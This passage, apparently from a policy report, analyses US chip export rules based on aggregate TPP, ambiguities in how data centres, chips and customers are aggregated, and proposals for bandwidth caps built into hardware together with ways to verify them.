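In January 2025 BIS based a worldwide licensing system on this measure. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes large clusters, so licensing decisions should depend partly on the amount of computing power.

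The rule sorted countries into three groups, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. Companies from 18 partner countries could generally get chips without a licence. BIS would, by default, refuse exports to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Each remaining country had an allowance of 790 million TPP, which it could double by giving the United States certain assurances.

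BIS equated 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 TPP each, almost exactly the TPP of an H100. The same allowance would cover 19,750 GB200 packages, or about 4,000 to 5,600 Rubin packages. If BIS had set the allowance at 50,000 chips instead, a country could have imported 9 to 13 times as much computing power by waiting for Rubin.

A separate exception for small buyers let each customer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. Under this exception, a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s) required advance notice to BIS, according to JD Supra.

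Large cloud companies from the partner countries could apply for a status that replaced the TPP limit with percentage limits. A company with this status could put at most 25% of its AI computing power in countries that had allowances, and at most 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with 10 billion TPP could have installed up to 700 million in one country with an allowance, nearly as much as that country's whole allowance.

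It was simple to calculate a shipment's TPP but harder to decide which allowance it used up. In its guidance, BIS gave the example of a company that buys chips under ordinary licences, which count toward the host country's allowance. If BIS then approves the company as a "national" validated end user, its later purchases count toward its own allowance instead of the country's, leaving more for other buyers there.

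BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so nobody found out how well it would work.

### The 12 million threshold

By then BIS was more concerned about chips that Chinese companies rented than about chips they bought. It had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an NVIDIA GPU could therefore legally rent one in another country. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that a US agency was mapping this practice in August 2026, after the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

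The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

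In H200s, that is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758

In GB200 NVL72 racks:

72 × 40,000 = 2,880,000 per rack

12,000,000 / 2,880,000 = 4.2

So a data centre can provide such companies with 757 H200s or four of these racks without exceeding the threshold. With Blackwell Ultra, at 4.32 million TPP per rack, the third rack would exceed it. A single Vera Rubin NVL72, at 10 to 14 million TPP, could be above or below the threshold, depending on whether NVIDIA's higher 4-bit speed counts as dense.

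The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model had an aggregate TPP of 32.4 million, 2.7 times the threshold. If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, DeepSeek could have done the same training on 757 H800s by taking 2.7 times as long. The threshold limits how fast a company can compute but not how much computing it does over several months.

The requirement also applies after the chips arrive. Suppose an operator in Japan imports 3,000 H200s for local customers and later wants to rent 800 of them, with an aggregate TPP of 12.7 million, to a Chinese company. According to BIS, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, would need a licence. Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case, so an operator above the threshold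 may still get a licence.

### Which buildings belong together

A limit per data centre gives operators a reason to spread chips over several buildings, just as a limit per chip gives designers a reason to split processors. Five sites with 11 million TPP each would each be below the threshold, although together they have 55 million.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". This description depends on what the network does and sets no minimum distance or link speed. BIS's 2024 proposal for large clusters, by contrast, used link speed.

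The WhiteFibre Continuum product joins two data centres 83 km apart and presents them to customers as one logical cluster, as Lagonsin reported in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026). It would be an easy case, because an operator that advertises two sites as one machine could hardly deny that they are linked.

Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel 83 km through fibre. That is nearly six times as long as a whole exchange of results took in the earlier example of tensor parallelism over NVLink, so the two sites could not sensibly split every layer of a model between them. But they could each train a copy of the model and pool the corrections from time to time. In the earlier example of data parallelism, each participant sent 40 GB, which would take 0.4 seconds on an 800 Gbit/s line. It is therefore reasonable to count the compute of such sites together, even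 though a test based on the links between individual chips would count them separately.

Ordinary cloud services are harder to classify. Many operators copy customers' data between sites and move work away from a busy or broken site. This is much like what the definition describes, although the operators may never use two sites for the same training run. Read literally, the definition could group together sites that cooperate only as a precaution against failures.

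It could also miss sites that do train together. If a Chinese developer rents 10 million TPP from each of two unrelated operators and passes model updates between their facilities, it can use 20 million TPP. Neither operator has linked its facility to the other's, and each may be unaware of the other's contract. The export regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but that would help only if something had made the operators suspicious.

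Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves listed-country customers. This could keep their sites from being added together, but they would use their hardware less efficiently. The separation would hinder a customer who wants one large training run much more than a customer running a finished model, because requests from different users are independent and a developer can divide them among separate sites with little loss.

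### Which chips enter the sum

The threshold applies to chips in entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and to computers in entry 4A090 that contain those chips. Chips outside these entries do not count toward the threshold, however many the data centre has. For example, ten thousand H20s, which are outside 3A090, add nothing to the total, even though their combined TPP of 23.7 million is nearly twice the threshold.

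What counts also depends on whether the maker designed or marketed the chips for data centres. If it did neither, an operator could install 3,000 chips with a TPP of 4,700 each, 14.1 million in total, and none of it would count.

The question of dies and packages returns here. Take a data-centre processor with two identical dies, each with a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 750 mm²:

| | One die | Package with two dies |
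|---|---:|---:|
| TPP | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| Performance density | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Density at which 3A090.b begins | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Covered by 3A090 | No | Yes |
| Contribution of 3,000 packages to aggregate TPP | 0 | 13.8 million |

The density is the same in both columns, but the density threshold falls from 3.2 to 1.6 once TPP reaches 2,400. If BIS counts the dies separately, a data centre with 3,000 of these packages has an aggregate TPP of zero. If it counts packages, which is the better reading of its rules, the data centre is over the aggregate TPP threshold.

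This problem affects only chips near the 3A090 thresholds. Each die of a B200 is covered on its own, so a data centre full of B200s has the same total under either reading. A regulator could remove the problem by including every processor designed for AI in the total, however weak, but operators would then have to count many small chips that add little to it.

### Which customers belong together

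Applying the rule requires identifying customers as well as chips. BIS looks at where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule just by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Indirect access also counts. If a cloud reseller in Singapore rents 1,000 H200s and passes the access on to a Chinese company, the data centre is providing that company with 15.8 million TPP. BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

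BIS's explanation is less clear about whether to add several Chinese customers together. In one passage it describes computing power provided to "an entity" with headquarters in a listed country, and in others to "companies". Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H200s at one site:

Each company: 300 × 15,832 = 4.7 million

All three: 900 × 15,832 = 14.2 million

The operator needs a licence if the threshold applies to the data centre's total for all such customers, but not if it applies to each customer separately. Using the total fits better with a rule that adds up linked sites, since that rule concerns the operator's facilities rather than any one customer. But a small operator with many Chinese customers would then need a licence even if none of them could train a large model with its share of the compute.

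BIS also considers the purpose of the work. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The same GPU can recommend products during the day and train a language model at night, so an operator that relies on this exemption has to know what its customers are running. It cannot learn this from the chip's datasheet or the network plan.

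### BIS's reasons and the early objections

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. It already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, and rented chips can do the same work. It says rented computing power could support, for example, the development of weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the control is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on physical shipments.

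The same rule also requires licences for exports to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and it changes the presumptions for chip foundries. This makes it hard to separate reactions to the data-centre threshold from reactions to its other provisions.

Some of the criticism concerns who wrote the rule. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

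Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre projects "contestable". It names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in public comments. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the threshold and the method.

An early estimate of the cost comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed contracts may still go ahead once the operator has a licence, so the figure does not yet measure lost business. SemiAnalysis also suggested that Chinese laboratories might train models at home and run them overseas. That would fit the advantage that separate sites below the threshold have for running models.

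A compute total leaves out any chips missing from the list it is based on. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips amounting to more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If all that power went to eight-GPU H200 servers drawing 10.2 kilowatts each, it would run about 1.2 million GPUs with an aggregate TPP of nearly 19 billion, more than 1,500 times the threshold for a data centre. The actual total depends on the mix of chips and how much power went to cooling, but even a much smaller total would mean that a limit on rented chips leaves out a large part of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

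### Clusters measured in H100s

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that advocates halting the development of superintelligent AI, uses a much lower threshold in the draft treaty it published in 2025. The draft regulates any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If officials convert by TPP, the limit is:

16 × 15,832 = 253,312

That is about a forty-seventh of the November 2026 threshold. The table compares it with the limits in the US rules.

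| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100s or H200s | GB200 NVL72 racks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI draft, cluster | 253,312 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Diffusion Rule, shipment that required notice | 3.2 million | 202 | 1.1 |
| November 2026 rule, data centre | 12 million | 758 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion Rule, customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 9.3 |
| Diffusion Rule, country | 790 million | 50,000 | 274 |

The limits differ because BIS wants to slow certain companies' access to large amounts of computing power, while MIRI wants an international body to be able to monitor nearly all hardware that could contribute to dangerous AI. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the parameters of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At their full 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take a little over four years to perform that many operations, and 16 would take about 200 years. But a model trained with far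 less computing can still be capable, and methods improve, so a treaty meant to last has a reason to start with a low limit.

Under the draft, chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links above 25 Gbit/s, or are networked for joint work. Three servers with eight H100s each are a regulated cluster if they are in the same building, even with no cable between them. BIS instead describes linked data centres as sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If a site must do all three, an operator could escape the definition by leaving one out. The draft's definition is much harder to escape because an operator would have to avoid all three of its conditions.

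But the treaty would also have to specify whether "the same place" means a room, a building or a campus. If a company has 12 H100s in each of two buildings on one campus, and the two groups are connected at 10 Gbit/s but run separate work, they could count as either one cluster of 24 or two unregulated groups of 12.

The H100-equivalent is at least a stable unit, because the H100's specifications will not change. The 2023 executive order counted operations per second without adjusting for the length of the numbers, so half as many GB200s could reach its threshold if their owners counted 4-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones. Converting chips to H100-equivalents by TPP avoids this, but it still counts 4-bit calculations in full, even though a developer may not be able to use them in training.

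If a cluster limit is low and set in a fixed unit, one or two chips will soon be enough to reach it as chips get faster. One Rubin package equals about 9 to 13 H100s, so two of them exceed the draft's cluster limit of 16 H100s. The two estimates of the WSE-3's dense speed put its TPP at either 250,000, just below that limit, or 254,112, just above it. If the higher estimate is right, a single uncut wafer has enough computing power to be regulated as a cluster, and the treaty would have to specify whether one chip can be a cluster.

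## Limits built into hardware and how to check them

A government can reword a legal limit when hardware changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote 3A090 a year after creating it. But nobody can change a fixed limit once the manufacturer has built it into a chip, for example by leaving out some of the ports where links connect.

A bandwidth limit built into silicon applies to particular ports on a particular die. Suppose the hardware limits a die's external ports to 400 GB/s in total. Nobody can speed them up, but a company that puts four of these dies in one package gets 1,600 GB/s. The designer of a fixed limit therefore has to choose the unit it applies to before knowing how later packages will be built.

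### What the proposals cap

The best-known proposal is the Fixed Set, from a 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues for RAND, a US research institute. They were looking for technical solutions that would exempt chips from entries 3A090 and 4A090, according to the subtitle reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a Fixed Set as a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but cannot easily be networked with other chips. The unit is thus a group, usually called a pod.

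*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a related idea, which began with a BIS request for comment, to restrict communication between chips to less than 1 GB/s outside an authorised pod. In that summary, the limit could apply to each chip or to the whole pod. For a pod of 128 chips, a per-chip limit would allow 128 times as much total bandwidth as a limit on the whole pod.

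Other descriptions count "chips" without specifying dies or packages. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from MIRI, gives 128 chips as an example of a fixed set. With GB200s, which have two dies per package and a TPP of 20,000 per die, the two readings are:

128 dies: 128 × 20,000 = 2.56 million TPP

128 packages: 128 × 40,000 = 5.12 million TPP

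If packages grow to ten such dies, 128 packages will have a TPP of 25.6 million, while 128 dies will still have 2.56 million.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares a fixed pod with an adjustable cap on either the number of connected chips or the total bandwidth between them. Its section on these mechanisms doesn't define a chip, and it lists how large a pod should be and how much outside bandwidth it should have as open research questions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also considers hard-coded limits on how many chips can connect, but says better methods of distributed training may quickly make such limits less effective.

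Two designs from 2026 define the unit more specifically, although both limit traffic through software or network equipment rather than a fixed cap in the chip. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit on traffic between nodes (servers), using two nodes with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the nodes, while running finished models sent less than 1 MB/s, apart from the initial loading of the model. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would prevent the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

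But a node can be almost any size. The test nodes each had a TPP of 9,984. In a separate estimate, Sarbakysh and Moskvin use a node of 72 GPUs. If the GPUs were GB200s, the node would have a TPP of 2.88 million, 288 times as much computing power under the same limit. They estimate that a node this large needs about 1.4 megabytes per second just to run a finished model, so the limit from the small test would be too low for it.

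Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* uses one GB200 NVL72 rack as its example of a pod and caps its outside traffic at 1 gigabit per second in each direction, or 0.25 GB/s in total. The company would also restrict the pod's memory. The memory limit matters because some training methods let each pod work on its own copy of a model and exchange results only occasionally. If a copy fits in one pod, a bandwidth cap alone does little to stop these methods.

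Lucid Computing assumes that training needs at least 8 bytes of memory per parameter. A GB200 rack with 13.5 terabytes of HBM could then hold a model of up to 1.7 trillion parameters during training. A Blackwell Ultra rack has about 20.7 terabytes, enough for 2.6 trillion. A cap "per rack" would allow this increase unless it also specified the memory.

Sources disagree somewhat about how soon manufacturers could build such limits into chips. MIRI's report estimates three to five years for a fixed set, while Ansari rates chip-level limits as speculative. Both describe limits in external network equipment as easier.

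### One cap through three generations

Suppose a government introduces a cap when each package contains one die with a TPP of 20,000, and wants to allow 400 GB/s out of that package. It could write the cap in any of these ways:

- 400 GB/s per die
- 400 GB/s per package
- 20 GB/s per 1,000 TPP

All three allow the first package the same bandwidth. The per-die cap here covers only links that leave the package, because a cap that also covered links between dies would make fast multi-die packages impossible.

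The next generation has two dies per package and the one after that has four. If the dies do not improve, the caps per die and per 1,000 TPP remain equivalent, and both allow 1 GB/s for every 50 TPP. Under the cap per package, the TPP per GB/s rises from 50 to 100 and then 200.

In practice dies also get faster, so in this table the TPP of each die doubles with every generation.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
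|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dies per package | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| TPP of one die | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| TPP of the package | 20,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| **Outside bandwidth of the package (GB/s)** | | | |
| Cap per die | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Cap per package | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Cap per 1,000 TPP | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| **TPP behind each GB/s** | | | |
| Cap per die | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Cap per package | 50 | 200 | 800 |
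| Cap per 1,000 TPP | 50 | 50 | 50 |

By the third generation, a package at the cap has 16 times as much computing power per GB/s as in the first generation. Whether this makes the cap stricter depends on the traffic.

A cluster with a total TPP of 3.2 million needs 160 first-generation packages or ten third-generation ones. In the earlier example of data parallelism, each package sends about 40 GB to pool its corrections. The cap limits each package to 200 GB/s, so the exchange takes 0.2 seconds in both generations. The newer packages are 16 times as fast, but each has 16 times as many training examples to process, so the time between exchanges also stays the same. The cap therefore slows this kind of training as much in the third generation as in the first.

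The other caps become looser for the same cluster. In the third generation, the exchange takes 0.05 seconds under the per-die cap and 0.0125 seconds under the per-1,000-TPP cap.

The cap per package becomes stricter for traffic that packages cannot combine, such as traffic from mixture-of-experts models. The cluster's packages have a combined outside bandwidth of 64,000 GB/s in the first generation and 4,000 GB/s in the third. Larger packages keep more of the traffic inside, but this may not make up for the sixteenfold reduction.

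A cap per 1,000 TPP would also become outdated as computing power outgrows link speed, partly for a physical reason. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains that a die's computing power increases with its area, but its links have to leave through its edge, much of which the memory connections already occupy. Four square dies arranged in a larger square have four times the area of one die but only twice the outer edge. The paper also describes optical links spread across the chip's area, which would remove this constraint.

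NVIDIA's products show how the choice would work in practice. *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* (2026) gives NVLink bandwidth as 900 GB/s for an H100 and 1,800 GB/s for a Blackwell GPU. Blackwell has two dies, so the bandwidth per die did not change. The table shows what would have happened if a government had set the H100's NVLink bandwidth, 57 GB/s per 1,000 TPP, as the maximum.

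| | GB200 package (GB/s) | Rubin package (GB/s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual NVLink bandwidth | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Allowed at 900 per die | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Allowed at 900 per package | 900 | 900 |
| Allowed at 57 per 1,000 TPP | 2,280 | 7,980–11,400 |

The cap per die would have allowed Blackwell's links but halved Rubin's. The cap per package would have restricted both, and the cap per 1,000 TPP would have restricted neither.

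### What a laboratory can measure

BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China already requires an independent laboratory to certify, before export, the technical capabilities that the exporter described in its licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a representative sample that it chooses itself.

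The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the laboratory to be able to confirm that the product's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and capacity of DRAM inside the package are "at or below" the figures in the application. The exporter must also explain any changes to the product's specifications since its launch. BIS does not set a sample size.

Testing a few chips is enough to check a product's design, because every unit should have the same design. Finding a small number of altered chips takes more tests. If 5% of a large shipment were altered, the laboratory would have to test 59 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and if 1% were altered, it would have to test 299.

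Memory capacity is the easiest figure to confirm, because a program can fill the memory and read everything back. The other figures are maximum speeds, and a speed test can show that a chip reaches a certain speed but can't rule out that it could go faster.

TPP, for example, is a theoretical peak, and real programs run below it. Suppose the laboratory's fastest program on AMD's MI325X reaches the equivalent of 17,000. That could be 81% of the advertised peak of 20,919, or 75% of an actual peak of 22,667, which would be over the ceiling. To tell which, the laboratory needs to know how many calculations the chip can do per clock cycle and its highest clock speed. It could get the number of calculations from design documents and measure the clock speed in a test, provided that no software setting keeps the clock below its maximum.

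A laboratory can also undercount interconnect bandwidth. If its test board uses only eight of a Blackwell package's 18 NVLink connections, it will measure 800 GB/s instead of 1,800 GB/s. The laboratory therefore has to count every connection on the package, including inactive ones. For chips with deliberately slowed links, such as NVIDIA's A800 and H800, it would also have to find out whether anyone could restore the original speed.

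Even a perfect test of these four figures would not measure the links between dies, because the definition of interconnect bandwidth excludes them. Two packages could each have four processing dies, a total TPP of 20,000 and 400 GB/s of external bandwidth. If neighbouring dies exchange data at 10,000 GB/s in the first package and 100 GB/s in the second, the first works as a single processor and the second works more like four small ones. The two packages would still get identical certificates if their memory were the same.

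This omission does little harm if the TPP ceiling applies to the whole package. But if an exporter treated each die as a separate integrated circuit, the laboratory could correctly confirm the TPP of every die even if the package as a whole was far over the ceiling. The laboratory's task is to check the exporter's numbers, and it has no authority to decide what counts as one circuit.

BIS could close this gap by requiring exporters to report the number of processing dies in each package and the bandwidth between them. A laboratory could measure that bandwidth fairly easily in Google's Ironwood package, because its software presents the two dies as separate devices. Measuring it would be harder in a Blackwell package, which appears to software as one GPU.

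### What an inspector can find inside a package

The company that assembles a package needs drawings that show where each die goes, so the simplest way to count the dies is to read those drawings. An inspector can then check the drawings against a sample.

X-rays pass through silicon more easily than through metal, so an X-ray image shows the solder joints and wiring that connect the dies. Removing the lid exposes the top layer of silicon. If dies are stacked, the inspector may have to count the layers by cutting through the package, which destroys it. TechInsights' teardown of Blackwell shows that a specialist company can identify the processing dies, memory stacks and silicon bridges in a finished product.

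Images show how many wires a link has but not how fast each wire runs. An inspector could estimate the link's maximum bandwidth from the length of the edge where two dies meet. *RailX* (2025) gives 1,317 GB/s per millimetre for UCIe, a standard for links between dies, and up to 128 GB/s per millimetre for optical links that leave the package. Ten millimetres of edge could carry about 13,170 GB/s between dies, but only up to 1,280 GB/s out of the package. If the inspector finds a long edge with dense wiring, the dies can probably work as one processor, even if the maker has published no speed.

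MIRI's report proposes that international inspectors review chip designs and check that a few randomly selected chips match them. Since the designs are commercially sensitive, a small group of experts from each country would do this under strict security.

Ansari cites a scheme for auditing AI companies whose highest level of assurance includes destructive testing of hardware samples. The scheme's creators called that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", but it also includes continuous monitoring for deception, and companies like TechInsights already take chips apart routinely.

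The lower the bandwidth cap, the more inspectors have to worry about hidden links. A concealed 500-megabit-per-second radio would add about 0.06 GB/s in one direction, which hardly matters under a cap of 400 GB/s. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limits as low as 1 megabit per second between pods, and the radio would be 500 times as fast. The report suggests enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Lucid Computing would have inspectors open the servers to look for undeclared network parts.

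### When one firm makes the dies and another packages them

A foundry can build a cap into each die, but the packaging company decides how many dies go into a package and which of their ports to connect. Suppose a rule allows 400 GB/s per package and the designer plans to use four dies. The foundry would have to limit each die's outside ports to 100 GB/s. If the packaging company then puts eight of these dies in one package, the package has 800 GB/s and breaks the rule, even though nobody has altered the dies.

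The division is even clearer in the wafer-size assemblies that *MoEntwine* (2025) describes. The manufacturer makes a large silicon interposer, then bonds tested dies onto it. Separate dies at the edge carry the links to other wafers. A cap built into those edge dies would limit how fast data leaves each one, but whoever assembles the wafer would decide how many edge dies to include and how many processing dies share them.

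One alternative is to set the cap after assembly, for example by permanently disabling some ports during the final test. This would allow a cap per package without fixing the number of dies in advance. But the regulator would have to trust the packaging company to set the cap, much as BIS relies on approved packaging companies under its foundry presumption.

Another option is to leave out the ports that connect a die to its neighbours. No packaging company could then join the dies at high speed, so the foundry would effectively fix the device boundary. The designer would lose the advantages of combining several dies, including better yields.

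A foundry can also be mistaken about its customer, as TSMC was with Huawei. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips through front companies. A cap on each die's outside bandwidth would have remained after such a sale, but it would not have stopped the new owner from joining dies inside a package.

Inspectors could compare the number of dies that leave the foundry with the number that reach finished products. MIRI's report recommends records of each transfer along the supply chain and inventory audits at factories. Suppose a foundry ships 100,000 dies for use in two-die packages, and the packaging company documents that it scrapped 2,000. The remaining 98,000 should make 49,000 packages. If the company can show only 45,000, then 8,000 dies are missing, and someone else may be putting more than two of them in each package.
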